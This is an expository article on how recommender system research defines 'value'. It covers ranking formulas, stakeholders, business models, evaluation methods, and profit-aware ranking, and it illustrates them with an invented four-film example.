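# How Recommender System Research Defines Value

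## What does a recommender system do, and who has a stake in it?

A recommender system is software that chooses which few items from a large collection a particular person will see. The items can be products, films, songs, news stories, job advertisements or other people's posts. Unlike a search engine, a recommender usually works without a query, using records of what the person did before, what other people did, and what the items are like. Castells and Jannach (2023), in *Recommender Systems*, date the foundations of the field mainly to the 1990s. In 1992 researchers at Xerox PARC built Tapestry, an email filter that used other readers' opinions of a message. In 1994 GroupLens automated the idea for news by finding people whose ratings resembled a given user's and recommending the articles those people had rated highly.

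GroupLens treated recommendation as filling in a table, with a row for each user, a column for each item and many blank cells to predict. Researchers now usually state the task more generally. A utility function f(u,i) gives every pair of user u and item i a number, and the system recommends the items with the highest numbers. The number represents how good an outcome is for somebody, but the definition doesn't specify for whom or in what way. In GroupLens it was a predicted rating, but Castells and Jannach point out that it could also include the profit of the company that runs the system. Researchers disagree about which of these numbers should count as value, but the rest of the system works in much the same way whichever one is used.

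### From a large pool to a short list

Scoring every item for every visit would take too long on a large service, so most systems work in steps. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes the common design. Moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. A fast, rough search then narrows the remaining pool, which may hold billions of items, to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. A slower model scores each candidate for this user at this moment, and the system sorts them by score. Many systems then re-rank the top items by comparing them with one another, for example to keep one topic from filling the screen. Names for the steps vary, and *From Generation to Consumption* (2025) calls the last three matching, ranking and re-ranking.

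The social network X has published much of its code, which allows a rare look at a real recommender system. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) follows one post through the 2025 release. The post is a reply by a user with the blue checkmark that X sells to subscribers, and the system scores it for a viewer who does not follow that user. The system first gathers about 1,700 candidate posts for the viewer's timeline. It drops duplicates, posts older than 48 hours and posts the viewer has already seen. It then adds information about each remaining post, such as whether the author has the checkmark and how well the post fits the viewer's interests. A model predicts the probability of each of 15 reactions the viewer might have, such as a like, a reply or a repost, and the system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results. Under the default settings, the code multiplies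 this post's score by 0.75 because it is a reply, and by 0.75 again because the viewer does not follow its author, which leaves 56% of the score. After a final round of filters, the system places the remaining posts in the timeline among the advertisements.

### The score, and where a view of value enters

The adding-up step has the same form on many platforms:

$$s(u,i) = \sum_b w_b \, P(b \mid u,i)$$

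Here s(u,i) is the score of item i for user u, b runs over the behaviours the platform chooses to predict, P(b | u,i) is the predicted probability that the user does b on seeing the item, and $w_b$ is the weight on that behaviour. Some terms use an expected amount, such as seconds of viewing, instead of a probability. A negative weight makes a behaviour, such as hiding a post, count against the item.

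Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, call the predictions in each term a forecasting task and the weighting a judgment by the platform. A forecast can turn out right or wrong, but data about clicks can't show that a reply is worth 27 likes. X used that rate in the weights it published in 2023, which were 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. In August 2026, X published new weights that cut the reply to 5.0.

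An invented example shows how such a change can reorder posts. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of replying to a provocative question, a 5% chance of reposting it and a 20% chance of liking it. For a joke, the chances are 4%, 20% and 60%. Under the 2023 weights, the question scores 1.50 and the joke 1.04. If only the reply weight changes, falling to 5.0, the question scores 0.65 and the joke 0.70, so the joke now ranks higher even though the predicted chances are the same. Such reversals may be uncommon in practice. Li and Gao put the new weights into their reconstruction of X's 2023 system and ran it on posts about the 2024 US election. The order of posts hardly changed (the rank correlation with the old order was 0.995), though more extreme weights changed it a great deal.

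Instagram's main feed uses the same kind of sum. *Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Instagram's owner, Meta, reports that the company tunes the weights through live experiments to find the values that do best on a few top-level metrics. Staff therefore have to choose those metrics, but they don't have to decide directly what a like is worth. The paper also found that the forecasts reflect the viewer's habits as well as the item. The predicted chance of a like had a rank correlation of 0.69 with how often that viewer had liked things in the past. The like term therefore counts for more on every post shown to a frequent liker, whatever the post itself adds.

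A platform's idea of value is clearest in its weights, but it also shows in which behaviours the platform chooses to predict, what it filters out and which multipliers it applies afterwards. Stray and colleagues note that many systems add signals unrelated to engagement (observable use such as clicks, likes and viewing time), such as the credibility of a news source. Still, an outsider learns little without the weights. In X's 2025 code, all 30 ranking weights defaulted to zero and the real values were stored elsewhere, so Bekavac and Mayer could see which reactions the system predicted but not how it weighted them.

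Some newer systems, such as OneRec, have no such sum. Instead, a single model generates the recommended items directly. *Gryphon-v2* (2026) describes how developers train these models further against a reward, which may come from users' actual reactions or from another model that estimates their preferences. The platform then expresses its judgment through the reward. These systems have not displaced the older design. According to *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (2026), generative models are still usually used to supply candidates to a separate ranker.

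### Users, providers, platforms and everyone else

Almost every discussion of recommender systems involves three parties. The user receives the recommendations. The provider, who may be a seller, a film studio, a musician or someone who posts videos, supplies the items. The platform runs the system and sets the weights it uses to rank items. All three gain from a good match, but their interests can easily conflict. Jannach and Zanker (2022), in *Value and Impact of Recommender Systems*, give the example of a hotel-booking site. The traveller wants the hotel that suits them best. A hotel chain wants to appear often, and may especially want to fill a hotel with too many empty rooms. The site earns most from whichever hotel brings the highest margin or commission.

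In *De-centering the (Traditional) User*, Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues (2025) consider a wider range of stakeholders, using a hypothetical music-streaming service as their main example. Upstream stakeholders are affected by recommendations through the provider's side but don't supply the items themselves. A songwriter, for instance, earns royalties when the service plays a song, but the item it recommends is somebody's recording of that song. Downstream stakeholders are affected by what users go on to choose. If listeners start to like an artist, the owner of a concert venue may sell more tickets. In another example, a system suggests children's books to teachers, who are the users, and the children are downstream. Third parties have no direct dealings with the system but still have an interest in how it works. Their example is from job recommendation, where government agencies enforce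 the law against discrimination in hiring.

The artist's role is less obvious. The paper's list of goals places artists upstream with songwriters and treats the record label as the provider, though artists could also count as providers because people listen to their performances. Which role fits probably depends on whether the artist deals with the service directly. The list is useful mainly because it shows how differently the parties would measure success. The label looks at revenue and exposure, meaning how often and how prominently its music appears. The listener cares about enjoyment and well-being, the venue about ticket sales, and the streaming company about revenue and keeping its customers. A service that favours famous artists because they bring in more money makes it harder for unknown ones to build an audience.

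Jannach and Zanker also count society as a whole as a stakeholder, because a very large news or social media platform can affect how people see politics. They suggest that this effect may be greater than the sum of the effects on individual users, because users pass their opinions on to others.

The word "provider" is a trap for anyone who reads across this literature. Burke and colleagues use it for whoever stands behind the item. Jannach and Zanker write "recommendation service provider" for the platform, and call the sources of the items "suppliers". When Castells and Jannach mention "provider profit", they too mean the platform's. So a claim that some method raises provider profit may mean that an online shop earns more, or that the sellers on it do, and these can be opposite results. ("Consumer", by contrast, nearly always means the user.)

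### How platforms earn money

Most commercial platforms earn their income from sales, advertising or subscriptions, and each source gives them a different reason to care what they recommend. In *Price and Profit Awareness in Recommender Systems*, Jannach and Adomavicius (2017) stress that a recommender's income is usually linked to the income of the whole site, because few recommenders are now standalone businesses.

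Under a sales model, the platform makes money when someone buys. A shop earns a margin on its own stock, while a marketplace takes a commission on what its sellers earn. *Algorithmic Collusion or Competition* (2023) gives Amazon and the Chinese marketplace Tmall as examples of marketplaces. The platform can estimate the income from a recommendation by multiplying the chance of a purchase by what the purchase would bring in. Stray and colleagues observe that direct optimisation for profit is most developed in online shopping.

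Platforms funded by advertising sell users' attention, so longer visits generally leave room for more advertisements. But separate systems with different objectives often choose the content and the advertisements, as Stray and colleagues point out, and this weakens the link between content recommendation and advertising.

An extra hour of viewing by a subscriber earns the platform nothing by itself. Revenue depends on whether the customer is still paying next month or next year, and Stray and colleagues say that current recommenders struggle with outcomes that far off. The platform also has to consider costs. Burke and colleagues note that Spotify discloses, near the bottom of its page on recommendations, that commercial considerations, such as the cost of content, may sometimes influence what it recommends. They call such openness rare.

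Real companies mix these models. *Platform Recommendation and Competition in Search Markets* (2026) analyses a platform that charges sellers for advertising and takes a fixed share of each sale. *Mechanism Design for Ad-Supported Platforms* (2026) distinguishes subscription services without advertisements, free services funded by advertisements, and hybrids. In its idealised mathematical model, the subscription platform chooses the highest quality, the purely ad-funded platform chooses the lowest, and hybrids fall in between. Some organisations, including certain news publishers, may not run a recommender to make money.

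### Two ways to test a recommender

Whatever its goals, a platform needs a way to tell whether a new version of its recommender does better than the old one. One way is offline evaluation, which uses recorded data. For example, a film service with a year of rental data might train the new version on the first ten months, then count how many rentals from the last two appear among its suggestions. This is quick and cheap, and no user sees a bad recommendation. But the data mostly record how people reacted to what the old system showed them. If the new version suggests a good film that the old one rarely showed, the data probably contain no rental of it, so the suggestion counts as a mistake.

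An A/B test is a live experiment. The platform randomly assigns some users to the current version (A) and others to a new version (B), without telling them which they have. It then compares the two groups on purchases, viewing time, cancellations or other measures it tracks. Castells and Jannach say a test typically takes weeks. Because tests take that long and may give people a worse service, platforms use offline evaluation to decide which ideas to A/B test.

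This works well only if the two methods agree, but in 2023 Castells and Jannach reported that the correlation between them was often weak or missing. Chen and colleagues' live experiments at Instagram similarly suggested that their offline check was good for screening out unpromising signals but not for ranking the rest. The gap matters because most academics have no platform to experiment on and so rely mainly on recorded data.

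### Four films and one slot

A platform with perfect forecasts would still have to decide how to use them. A film-rental service, for example, might have one free slot on a user's home page and four films that could fill it. The service keeps a margin on each rental. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Film | Chance of a rental if shown | Minutes watched if rented | Platform margin per rental (US dollars) | Share of renters who later call the film worth their time | Provider |
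| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.50 | 30 | 0.40 | 0.4 | Large studio |
| B | 0.30 | 50 | 0.80 | 0.9 | Mid-sized studio |
| C | 0.20 | 60 | 2.00 | 0.5 | Independent |
| D | 0.40 | 70 | 0.50 | 0.3 | Large studio (same as A) |

The minutes, the margin and the later verdict all depend on a rental, so each must be multiplied by the chance of a rental to compare what the films yield each time they fill the slot. If the service showed film B to 1,000 users like this one, about 300 would rent it and watch for 50 minutes each. The service would keep 240 dollars, and 270 people would later say the film had been worth their time. The service can read the rentals, minutes and margins from its own records, but it has to ask people whether the film was worth their time.

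## What do researchers mean when they say a recommendation has value?

Research on recommender systems rarely defines value. Most of it assumes that an item matching a user's interests is worth recommending, and that a platform will benefit from recommending such items. In the four-film example, this assumption means recommending film A, because the user is most likely to rent it.

There is evidence for the assumption. *Multistakeholder Recommendation* (Abdollahpouri, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2020), a survey of work on recommenders that affect several parties, cites studies in which recommendations fitted to users' preferences raised sales or clicks, and others in which irrelevant recommendations lowered users' trust. The field's history also helps explain why researchers settled on the assumption. Early recommenders handled newsgroup posts, which had no price, or suggested films and restaurants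 without selling them. These systems earned no more from one suggestion than from another, so researchers had little reason to ask who gained.

The figures for the four films show that a service can go wrong by treating the film users are most likely to rent as the best one to recommend. If the service shows film A to 1,000 users, about 500 rent it, the service keeps 200 dollars, and 200 people later say the film was worth their time. Film B would have brought in 240 dollars and pleased 270 people. On these figures, B is better for both the platform and users as a group, so their interests don't conflict here.

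A correct prediction may also change nothing. Jannach and Zanker give the example of a Star Wars fan who would have watched the next sequel anyway. Recommending it is accurate, but the fan gains nothing and the platform loses a chance to promote something else. They also describe a live test at an online DVD shop that compared two recommenders with no recommender. One learned from customers' purchases and raised sales by 35% among people who bought something. The other learned from the pages customers had viewed and didn't raise sales, though it was also designed to match their interests.

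On a dating site, what helps the user can hurt the business. Abdollahpouri and colleagues note that the best outcome for users is to find a partner at once and never come back.

### From goals to metrics

Jannach and Adomavicius (2016), in *Recommendations with a Purpose*, complained that researchers seldom ask what a good recommendation is. In practice, researchers treated a system as good if it did well on whichever metric they had chosen. Jannach and Adomavicius looked at 63 long papers from the previous two years of RecSys, a leading conference in the field. About 85% measured accuracy, while only about 20% used a business or domain measure, such as how often users clicked.

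They proposed working from goals to metrics in four steps. The overarching goal is the reason somebody uses or runs the system. The purpose is the effect the system should have, the task is what the algorithm must do to produce that effect, and the metric measures how well it does so. In their example, a music service wants more revenue from loyal customers (the goal), so it tries to get more people to renew their subscriptions each month (the purpose). It recommends artists who suit a listener's taste but whom the listener probably doesn't know (the task). It can then measure how well the artists match that taste, how unfamiliar they are, and how many subscribers renew (the metrics).

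The same task can serve different purposes. On a film site, finding good items may give the user an enjoyable evening and keep them on the site longer, which serves the platform. The paper lists ten purposes for users and nine for platforms, which it calls "providers". Some have little to do with predicting taste. For example, a user may want a reminder to buy something again, and a platform may want its pages to look freshly updated.

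Jannach and Adomavicius conclude that researchers may often need to measure value for the user and value for the platform separately, and that a standard accuracy score may capture neither. A list that better fits predicted preferences won't necessarily lead people to watch more or enjoy it more. Their argument relies on hypothetical examples, though the DVD test is consistent with their conclusion. Working on a single narrow problem let researchers share data and compare results, which would be harder if they studied purposes that matter only to job boards or only to grocers. Jannach and Adomavicius acknowledge this difficulty and ask for new metrics that work across domains, each checked in user studies or live tests.

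### Value for several parties

The purposes framework has one list for users and one for platforms, but none for the people who supply the items. Multi-stakeholder research added them. Burke and colleagues date the term to 2017, the year in which Abdollahpouri, Burke and Mobasher published *Recommender Systems As Multistakeholder Environments*. The idea, and nearly the same word, had appeared a year earlier in a workshop paper by Burke, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2016), *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Utility Evaluation of Recommender Systems*. It replaced the single measure of success with three:

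$$U = \left( \sum_{v} U_v,\; \sum_{d} U_d,\; U_s \right)$$

Here $U_v$ is the utility of user v, $U_d$ the utility of supplier d, and $U_s$ the utility of the system's owner. The researchers tried this out by simulating a film service with a public collection of a million ratings. A user gained one point for each recommended film they had rated above 3 out of 5. A studio gained one point each time the system recommended one of its films, and the owner gained one point for every user and every studio that had gained anything.

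The researchers then re-ranked the lists to favour studios whose films the system had not yet shown. The users' total fell by 3.8%, while the studios' rose by 7.8% and the owner's by 5.3%. The researchers don't claim that a point for a user is worth the same as a point for a studio, so judging whether the new ranking was better overall requires deciding how much each party's gain or loss should count.

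By 2017 the idea had a general definition. Burke and Abdollahpouri (2017), in *Patterns of Multistakeholder Recommendation*, described it as recommendation in which algorithms and evaluation represent the interests of several parties. Abdollahpouri, Adomavicius and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Personalization*, an earlier and longer version of the 2020 survey, stated formally how this departs from the older view. In a system built only around the user, the score f should keep the order of the user's own preferences:

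$$r_{ui} \ge r_{uj} \;\Rightarrow\; f(u,i) \ge f(u,j)$$

$r_{ui}$ is user u's recorded response to item i, such as a rating. If the user rated one film 5 and another 4, the system must score the first at least as high as the second. A multi-stakeholder system may break this rule, for example to give a small studio a fairer share of recommendations. Its scores then only sort items and no longer predict what the user prefers. To understand them, an analyst has to find out whose interests they reflect.

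Drawing on management theory, the 2020 survey defined a stakeholder as any person or group that can affect, or is affected by, the recommendations users receive. It also distinguished between measuring the effects on several parties, building their interests into the algorithm, and consulting them during design. A platform could do the first without the others, for example by checking how sellers fare under a ranking that doesn't account for their interests.

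An obvious objection is that every ranking serves the organisation that builds the system, whatever its designers call it. The 2019 version concedes that this is trivially true, but replies that the interesting question is how an organisation takes account of other parties. That is a fair answer for someone who wants to analyse rankings, but it leaves open whether a studio's gain is valuable in itself or only because an unhappy studio might take its films elsewhere. In the 2016 simulation, the owner considered studios' gains because unhappy studios might leave.

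### Where business value comes from

Jannach and Zanker sort value by how it arises. They borrow a model of online business with four sources of value, which they call drivers.

Efficiency means saving time and money. Users search less, and a shop can give automated sales advice to each additional customer at almost no cost. Complementarities are gains from combining products or sales channels, as when a shop suggests accessories for an item the customer is viewing. Lock-in is whatever keeps customers from leaving. A service that has learned a listener's taste over several years is hard to replace, and its predictions may improve as more people use it. Novelty here means new kinds of business that would not have been feasible offline, not recommendations of new items. Jannach and Zanker include in this category both nudges towards healthier behaviour and steering customers towards more profitable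 products.

Those two are odd to group together, since one is meant to help the user and the other the platform. The model groups value by its source, and the same source can help one party while harming another. Switching costs, for example, help the platform by making it a burden for users to leave.

The drivers are also hard to measure separately. Jannach and Zanker match them to common business measures, such as clicks for efficiency and the length of visits for lock-in, but warn that none captures its driver exactly. A click is necessary for a successful match but doesn't prove one. At a subscription service, one good recommendation may both save a customer's time and help keep that customer, and the data won't show how much of its value comes from each effect.

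Jannach and Zanker keep a weaker version of the original assumption. They hold that a platform can't create lasting value for itself without creating value for users. On this view, a platform can still profit from bad recommendations in the short run, and strong lock-in could let it do so for quite a long time.

### Four economic senses of value

De Biasio, Montagna and colleagues (2023), in *A systematic review of value-aware recommender systems*, start from economics. They take four senses of value from a 1961 work by Miles and explain them with a mobile phone. Its use value is that it can make calls. Its estimated value is how attractive it is, so a phone with a colour screen has more than one with a black-and-white screen. Cost value is what the parts and assembly cost. Exchange value, in their account, concerns how the phone's worth changes over time, for instance after ten years. (Economists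 more often use "exchange value" for what a thing will fetch in trade.)

The review adds two ideas from marketing. The first is that value is the benefit a buyer expects minus the price. If a buyer expects a product to save them 50 dollars and it costs 30, its value to them is 20 dollars. The second is that value depends on how each person perceives the product, so the same product can be worth different amounts to two people.

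The algorithms in the review reflect little of this variety. In the simplest ones, value is a single number $v_i$ attached to item i, such as the profit on it, which the system combines with the user's predicted interest. That number is the same for every user, which doesn't fit the idea that value depends on perception. The review also lists five ways to define a recommender's business value: clicks, adoption of recommendations, sales and revenue, changes in which items sell, and engagement. Only sales and revenue are money, and the others are at best proxies, or indirect measures, for it.

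Burke and colleagues restate the four senses for a music service, which changes their meanings. Use value is now the extra revenue that useful recommendations bring in. Estimated value is the appeal of a large catalogue, cost value is the expense of getting an album onto the service, and exchange value is an artist's growing popularity. In the phone example, the person making the call had the use value, but here the company has it, so readers of this literature should check who receives the use value.

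### An amount or a principle

Burke and colleagues themselves define values differently, as standards that help a person choose and judge actions, following the psychologists Milton Rokeach and Shalom Schwartz. A stakeholder's values lead to goals, and those goals lead to measures. For instance, a streaming service that values customer loyalty can aim to keep its subscribers and then count how many stay. *Practitioners Versus Users* (2022) uses a similar definition, in which a value is "what a person or group of people consider important in life". This definition comes from value-sensitive design, an approach to building technology around what people care about.

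Value in the economic sense is an amount of benefit to somebody, whereas values are principles such as privacy, honesty or fairness. Film B earns the platform an average of 24 cents each time it fills the slot, and the platform can compare that with what another film would earn. A service that refuses to use viewing records without permission may be acting on a principle, whether or not anyone gains a measurable amount from it.

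A platform can measure many amounts of value from its records, but researchers usually have to ask people about the principles they hold. *Practitioners Versus Users* took a list of values from earlier research to focus groups of six or seven people. Each group included at least two people who build recommenders, two researchers in human-computer interaction, and two frequent users who said they cared about values. Such discussions can show which values people think a recommender should support, but they don't by themselves determine how much profit or accuracy a platform should give up for any of them.

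The two senses are still connected, because principles help people decide which amounts deserve attention. Burke and colleagues count profit and growth among a company's values, alongside human and social values such as well-being and fairness. A platform can also turn a principle into an amount. *Civic Ground Truth in News Recommenders* (2025) describes how the Dutch public broadcaster NPO uses an app to ask thousands of audience members every day about the public value of programmes they have watched. NPO turns the answers into a score, which it uses as a weight in its recommender. At Swedish Radio, journalists instead label stories that serve the broadcaster's public-service goals. A recommender treats a weight based on a principle like any other number, but the size of the weight depends on whom the broadcaster asked, and viewers and journalists could easily disagree.

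### Two meanings of "value-aware"

This double meaning makes the phrase "value-aware recommendation" ambiguous. According to De Biasio and colleagues, methods for making recommendations more profitable date from 2007, and Amatriain and Basilico first used the phrase in 2016. The title of a 2017 workshop, Value-Aware and Multi-Stakeholder Recommendation, paired it with the other new term. The 2020 survey by Abdollahpouri and colleagues treats value-aware systems as a type of multi-stakeholder system that explicitly pursues value for the platform instead of assuming that it follows from pleasing users. *Economic Recommender Systems* (De Biasio, Navarin and Jannach, 2023) uses the clearer name in its title for systems that directly pursue an organisation's economic goals, and identifies 135 relevant papers.

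The monetary meaning is common in current work on advertising. *UniVA* (2026), from the Chinese technology company Tencent, tests whether the system's candidates include the item the user went on to buy. It weights each success by gross merchandise value, the total price of the goods sold, so a sale worth 1,000 counts ten times as much as one worth 100. The paper's full title uses the term "value alignment" for this approach, though elsewhere in computing the term usually refers to human values.

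*Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (2026) also calls its training "value-aware", but part of that value is what the user is worth to the advertising business. Each training example is weighted by the user's long-term worth to the business multiplied by a number for the user's action, which is higher for a purchase than for a click. The system therefore learns more from the users who are worth most to advertisers.

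Bauer, Bagchi and colleagues (2024), in *Where are the Values?*, use "value-aware" to refer to human and journalistic values. They note that the term has usually referred to business value, and that researchers who study a wider range of values seldom use it. In their review of 183 papers on news recommenders, they found 40 values, which they sorted into five groups. More recently, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) fit the same pattern in *The 2nd Workshop on Human-Centered Recommender Systems*. They call for a move away from optimising engagement and towards trust, safety, fairness and well-being, which they call "human values".

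The two literatures barely overlap. Only 3% of the references in Bauer and colleagues' review also appear in De Biasio and colleagues' review of value-aware systems, partly because Bauer and colleagues cover only news. Both reviews cite a 2020 study by Lu and colleagues at a news organisation. Bauer and colleagues present it as work on the editorial values of freshness and surprise, while De Biasio and colleagues list it among methods that balance economic value for the organisation against customers' interests. Bauer and colleagues also found that researchers often propose an algorithm to serve some value but then test only its accuracy, and so return to assuming that relevance is enough.

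### Six conceptions of value

Engagement and welfare are easy to confuse, because both seem to concern the user. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, measures value as the extra engagement that recommendations produce. It expects better retention to reflect greater welfare, but makes no precise claim about welfare, because different explanations of why people chose as they did would have different implications for it. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) separates what people choose from what makes them better off. One of its measures is regret, the loss a person feels when the chosen option turns out worse than one they passed up. (In much recommender research "regret" means something else, the loss an algorithm runs up while it is still learning which items do well.)

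The table compares six conceptions of value. The last column gives the assumptions that connect what researchers can observe with the good they want to measure.

| Conception | Whose good it counts | What researchers observe | What they must assume |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relevance | The user's, and indirectly the platform's | Past ratings, clicks and purchases | Past choices show what the user wants now; getting it is good for the user; the user would not have found it anyway |
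| Money | The platform's | Sales, prices, margins and commissions | The recommendation caused the sale, and did not cost the platform trust and later sales |
| Engagement | The platform's, and the user's if use reflects benefit | Clicks, time spent and return visits | People use more of what they value; more use brings the platform more income |
| Welfare | The user's, all things considered | Later verdicts, survey answers and reported regret | People can judge what made them better off, and their answers reflect it |
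| Provider benefit | That of sellers, studios, artists and creators | Exposure, sales, royalties and audience size | Exposure leads to income or recognition; one provider's gain is not simply another's loss |
| Wider values | That of people outside the system or of society, or no particular person's | Ratings by the public or by editors; features of the recommended list, such as its diversity | The right people chose the values, and the measure is faithful to them |

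## How much money is a recommendation worth to the platform?

A platform can estimate the value of its recommender in several ways, and the estimates differ enormously. *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (Jannach and Jugovac, 2019) gathers published results from live systems and sorts them by the five usual measures of business value, from clicks to engagement. These results are at least seven years old. They also depend heavily on what each company compared its new system with, which was sometimes no recommender and sometimes a plain list of popular items.

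### From clicks to revenue

Clicks are the easiest measure to count but the least directly tied to revenue. Personalised recommendations on Google News drew 38% more clicks than a list of popular stories. A later version drew about 30% more clicks than the earlier one among fairly active users, but those users clicked less on other parts of the page, and there was no gain for the site as a whole. At eBay, a new model for ranking similar items raised clicks by about 3% and revenue by 6% during the test. Revenue may have risen more than clicks because the model ranked items by their estimated chance of a purchase.

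Platforms can get a measure closer to revenue by counting only the clicks that lead people to use the item. YouTube has counted a click only if the user then watched a certain share of the video, and Netflix has counted how often people played a title after choosing it from a recommendation. Even these measures can mislead. In a test on a marketplace for mobile games, neither page views nor downloads reliably predicted sales. Some algorithms tended to recommend games with a free trial, which people downloaded often, but the test could not measure how many of those people later paid for the full version.

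Revenue is the most informative measure, but a platform has to decide which revenue to count. After one online grocer introduced a recommender, purchases directly from the recommendation lists added only 0.3% to revenue. Yet sales in one category rose by up to 26%, because customers got ideas from the lists and then found the products elsewhere on the site. Counting only purchases from the lists would have missed most of that effect.

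Jannach and Jugovac found that sales usually rose by 1% to 5% where companies measured them directly. They call this impressive because even a lasting 1% gain is a lot of money for a large business. Much larger increases generally need explaining. In a week-long test at eBay, the value of goods bought through one part of the site rose by almost 500%, probably largely because the old method was weak. Layout can also matter more than the algorithm. A news site got 35% more clicks from a better algorithm, then another 100% from changing the size and position of the recommendation box.

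A recommender can also make money without selling more items, if people buy different ones. A shop earns more when a customer chooses a product with a higher margin, or starts buying from a department they had never visited. An interactive adviser for premium cigars shifted purchases from a few bestsellers towards less popular products. Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, found a shift towards popular products in a randomised experiment with over 1.1 million users of an online retailer. Their recommender used collaborative filtering, which suggests what similar customers bought. Individual customers often explored more of the catalogue, and niche products sold more, but popular products gained even more, so the niche products' share of sales fell. Whether either shift increases profit depends on the products' margins, and bestsellers sometimes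 have low ones.

A subscription service makes money by retaining subscribers, and engagement is mainly a sign of retention. Netflix staff estimated that recommendation and personalisation together were worth more than 1 billion dollars a year, because these systems had cut the rate at which subscribers left by several percentage points over the years. For comparison, the company's total revenue in 2017 was about 11.7 billion dollars. Jannach and Jugovac note that Netflix did not explain in detail how it reached the estimate. The estimate is also hard to check, even for Netflix, because so few subscribers leave in any given month that the company has trouble linking a change in that number to a change in the algorithm.

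### Credited sales and caused sales

The most quoted figures in this field are much larger than 5%. Netflix once reported that 75% of what people watched came from some kind of recommendation. YouTube reported that 60% of clicks on its home screen went to recommendations, and Amazon's chief executive said in 2006 that cross-selling accounted for about 35% of the company's sales. These figures measure how people reached an item, so we can't tell from them what people would have done without the recommendation.

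The distinction is easy to write down. Let $p_i^1$ be the chance that a user buys item i when the platform recommends it, $p_i^0$ the chance that the same user buys it anyway, and $v_i$ the platform's margin. Then, each time the platform shows the item,

$$\text{credited} = p_i^1 v_i, \qquad \text{caused} = (p_i^1 - p_i^0)\, v_i$$

In the four-film example, film A has a 50% chance of being rented if shown. Suppose it is a well-advertised hit, and 40% of the users shown it would have found and rented it on their own. Over 1,000 showings, the platform attributes 500 rentals and 200 dollars to the recommendation, but the recommendation caused only 100 of those rentals and 40 dollars of that revenue. Suppose film C is little known, and only 2% would have found and rented it on their own. Over 1,000 showings, the platform attributes 400 dollars to the recommendation, which caused 360 dollars of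 that revenue.

Even the caused figure can overstate the gain to the business as a whole. If the user who rents film C would otherwise have rented film B from another part of the site, the platform gains 2.00 dollars but loses 0.80. The same happened with clicks at Google News. Some recommendations may also be little more than shortcuts. Wan, Kumar and Li (2023), in *How Do Product Recommendations Help Consumers Search Products?*, list easier navigation as one way recommendations can help shoppers, alongside showing them higher-value products and giving them more information. A shopper who uses a recommendation instead of the search box saves time, but the shop may not sell anything extra. On a service like Netflix, where almost everything on the screen is a recommendation of some kind, a high share of viewing from recommendations is almost inevitable.

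The grocer's result shows that credited sales can also understate a recommendation's effect, because they leave out purchases it prompted indirectly. Overstatement is probably the larger problem in most settings, but a particular platform can't tell which it has without a comparison group.

The most reliable way to measure what recommendations are worth is to compare users who see them with randomly chosen users who don't, as the DVD shop did. Many companies have not done this. One video-on-demand service estimated a 15.5% rise in sales by comparing the weeks before and after it introduced a recommender for everyone. An online bookshop's revenue fell by 17% when it temporarily removed its recommenders, though the season may have contributed. Most A/B tests compare two algorithms, so they measure the gain from switching between them rather than the value of having recommendations at all. Detecting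 a 0.5% change in revenue can also take millions of users, and many of the published tests had around a thousand or fewer.

If the goal is to cause sales, a platform should arguably choose recommendations by the sales they would cause, and pass over items like the Star Wars sequel that a fan would have watched anyway. Jannach and Adomavicius describe a similar argument from marketing research in their 2017 paper on prices and profit. The difficulty is estimating $p_i^0$, which requires records of users who did not see the item recommended. The platform can only be sure of getting comparable records by sometimes withholding recommendations it expects to work.

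### Ranking by expected profit

Most profit-aware methods set that problem aside and use the ordinary chance of a purchase. The basic formula follows from two possible outcomes. If the platform shows item i, the user buys it with probability $p_i$ and the platform earns the margin $v_i$, which is the price minus the cost. Otherwise it earns nothing. The average over many such users is

$$E[\text{profit}_i] = p_i v_i + (1-p_i)\cdot 0 = p_i v_i$$

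To fill a list of k places, the platform takes the k items with the highest product of rental probability and margin. For the four films, the formula gives 0.20 dollars for A, 0.24 for B, 0.40 for C and 0.20 for D. Film C therefore gets the slot, although users are least likely to rent it. It is two fifths as likely to be rented as film A, but its margin is five times as high, which more than makes up for the difference.

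The zero in the formula is a strong assumption. It says that nothing bad happens when a user sees a suggestion they don't want. Researchers who doubted this added ways to keep the list close to users' interests. One is a relevance floor:

$$\max_i \; p_i v_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad p_i \ge \zeta$$

Here ζ is the lowest chance of a purchase the platform will accept. If ζ is 0.25, the platform excludes film C and recommends film B. The 2023 review of economic recommender systems by De Biasio and colleagues describes related limits. One method also excludes items that cost more than the user's budget, and another rejects any re-ranked list that differs too much from the original.

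A weighted sum is the other common variant:

$$\text{score}_i = \delta\, p_i + (1-\delta)\, v_i$$

The weight δ runs from 0 (only margin counts) to 1 (only relevance counts). It is harder to interpret than a floor because the weighted sum adds a probability to an amount of money. With δ at 0.9, film A wins if margins are in dollars, but film C wins easily if they are in cents. A platform therefore has to put the two quantities on a common scale before the weight means anything. The sum also rewards a high margin on an item that almost nobody will buy, which the product $p_i v_i$ does not.

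| Rule for the slot | Film shown | Platform's margin per 1,000 users (US dollars) | Users who later call the film worth their time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest chance of a rental | A | 200 | 200 |
| Highest expected profit | C | 400 | 100 |
| Highest expected profit, with a floor of 0.25 | B | 240 | 270 |
| Weighted sum, δ = 0.9, margins in dollars | A | 200 | 200 |
| Weighted sum, δ = 0.9, margins in cents | C | 400 | 100 |

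The floor gives users the best result in this table only because of where it happens to be set. A floor of 0.45 would leave film A as the only candidate.

Jannach and Adomavicius simulated how profit and accuracy change when a recommender lowers the minimum predicted rating a film needs to be recommended. They used a public collection of a million film ratings and gave each film a random profit between 0 and 4 dollars, averaging 2. Their program re-ranked each user's top ten by profit, using only films above the minimum. They first assumed that every user buys one film from the list. Lowering the minimum to about 4.5 out of 5 raised the average profit from about 2 dollars to about 3 with very little loss of accuracy. At a minimum of 4, profit was more than 80% higher and accuracy less than 10% lower.

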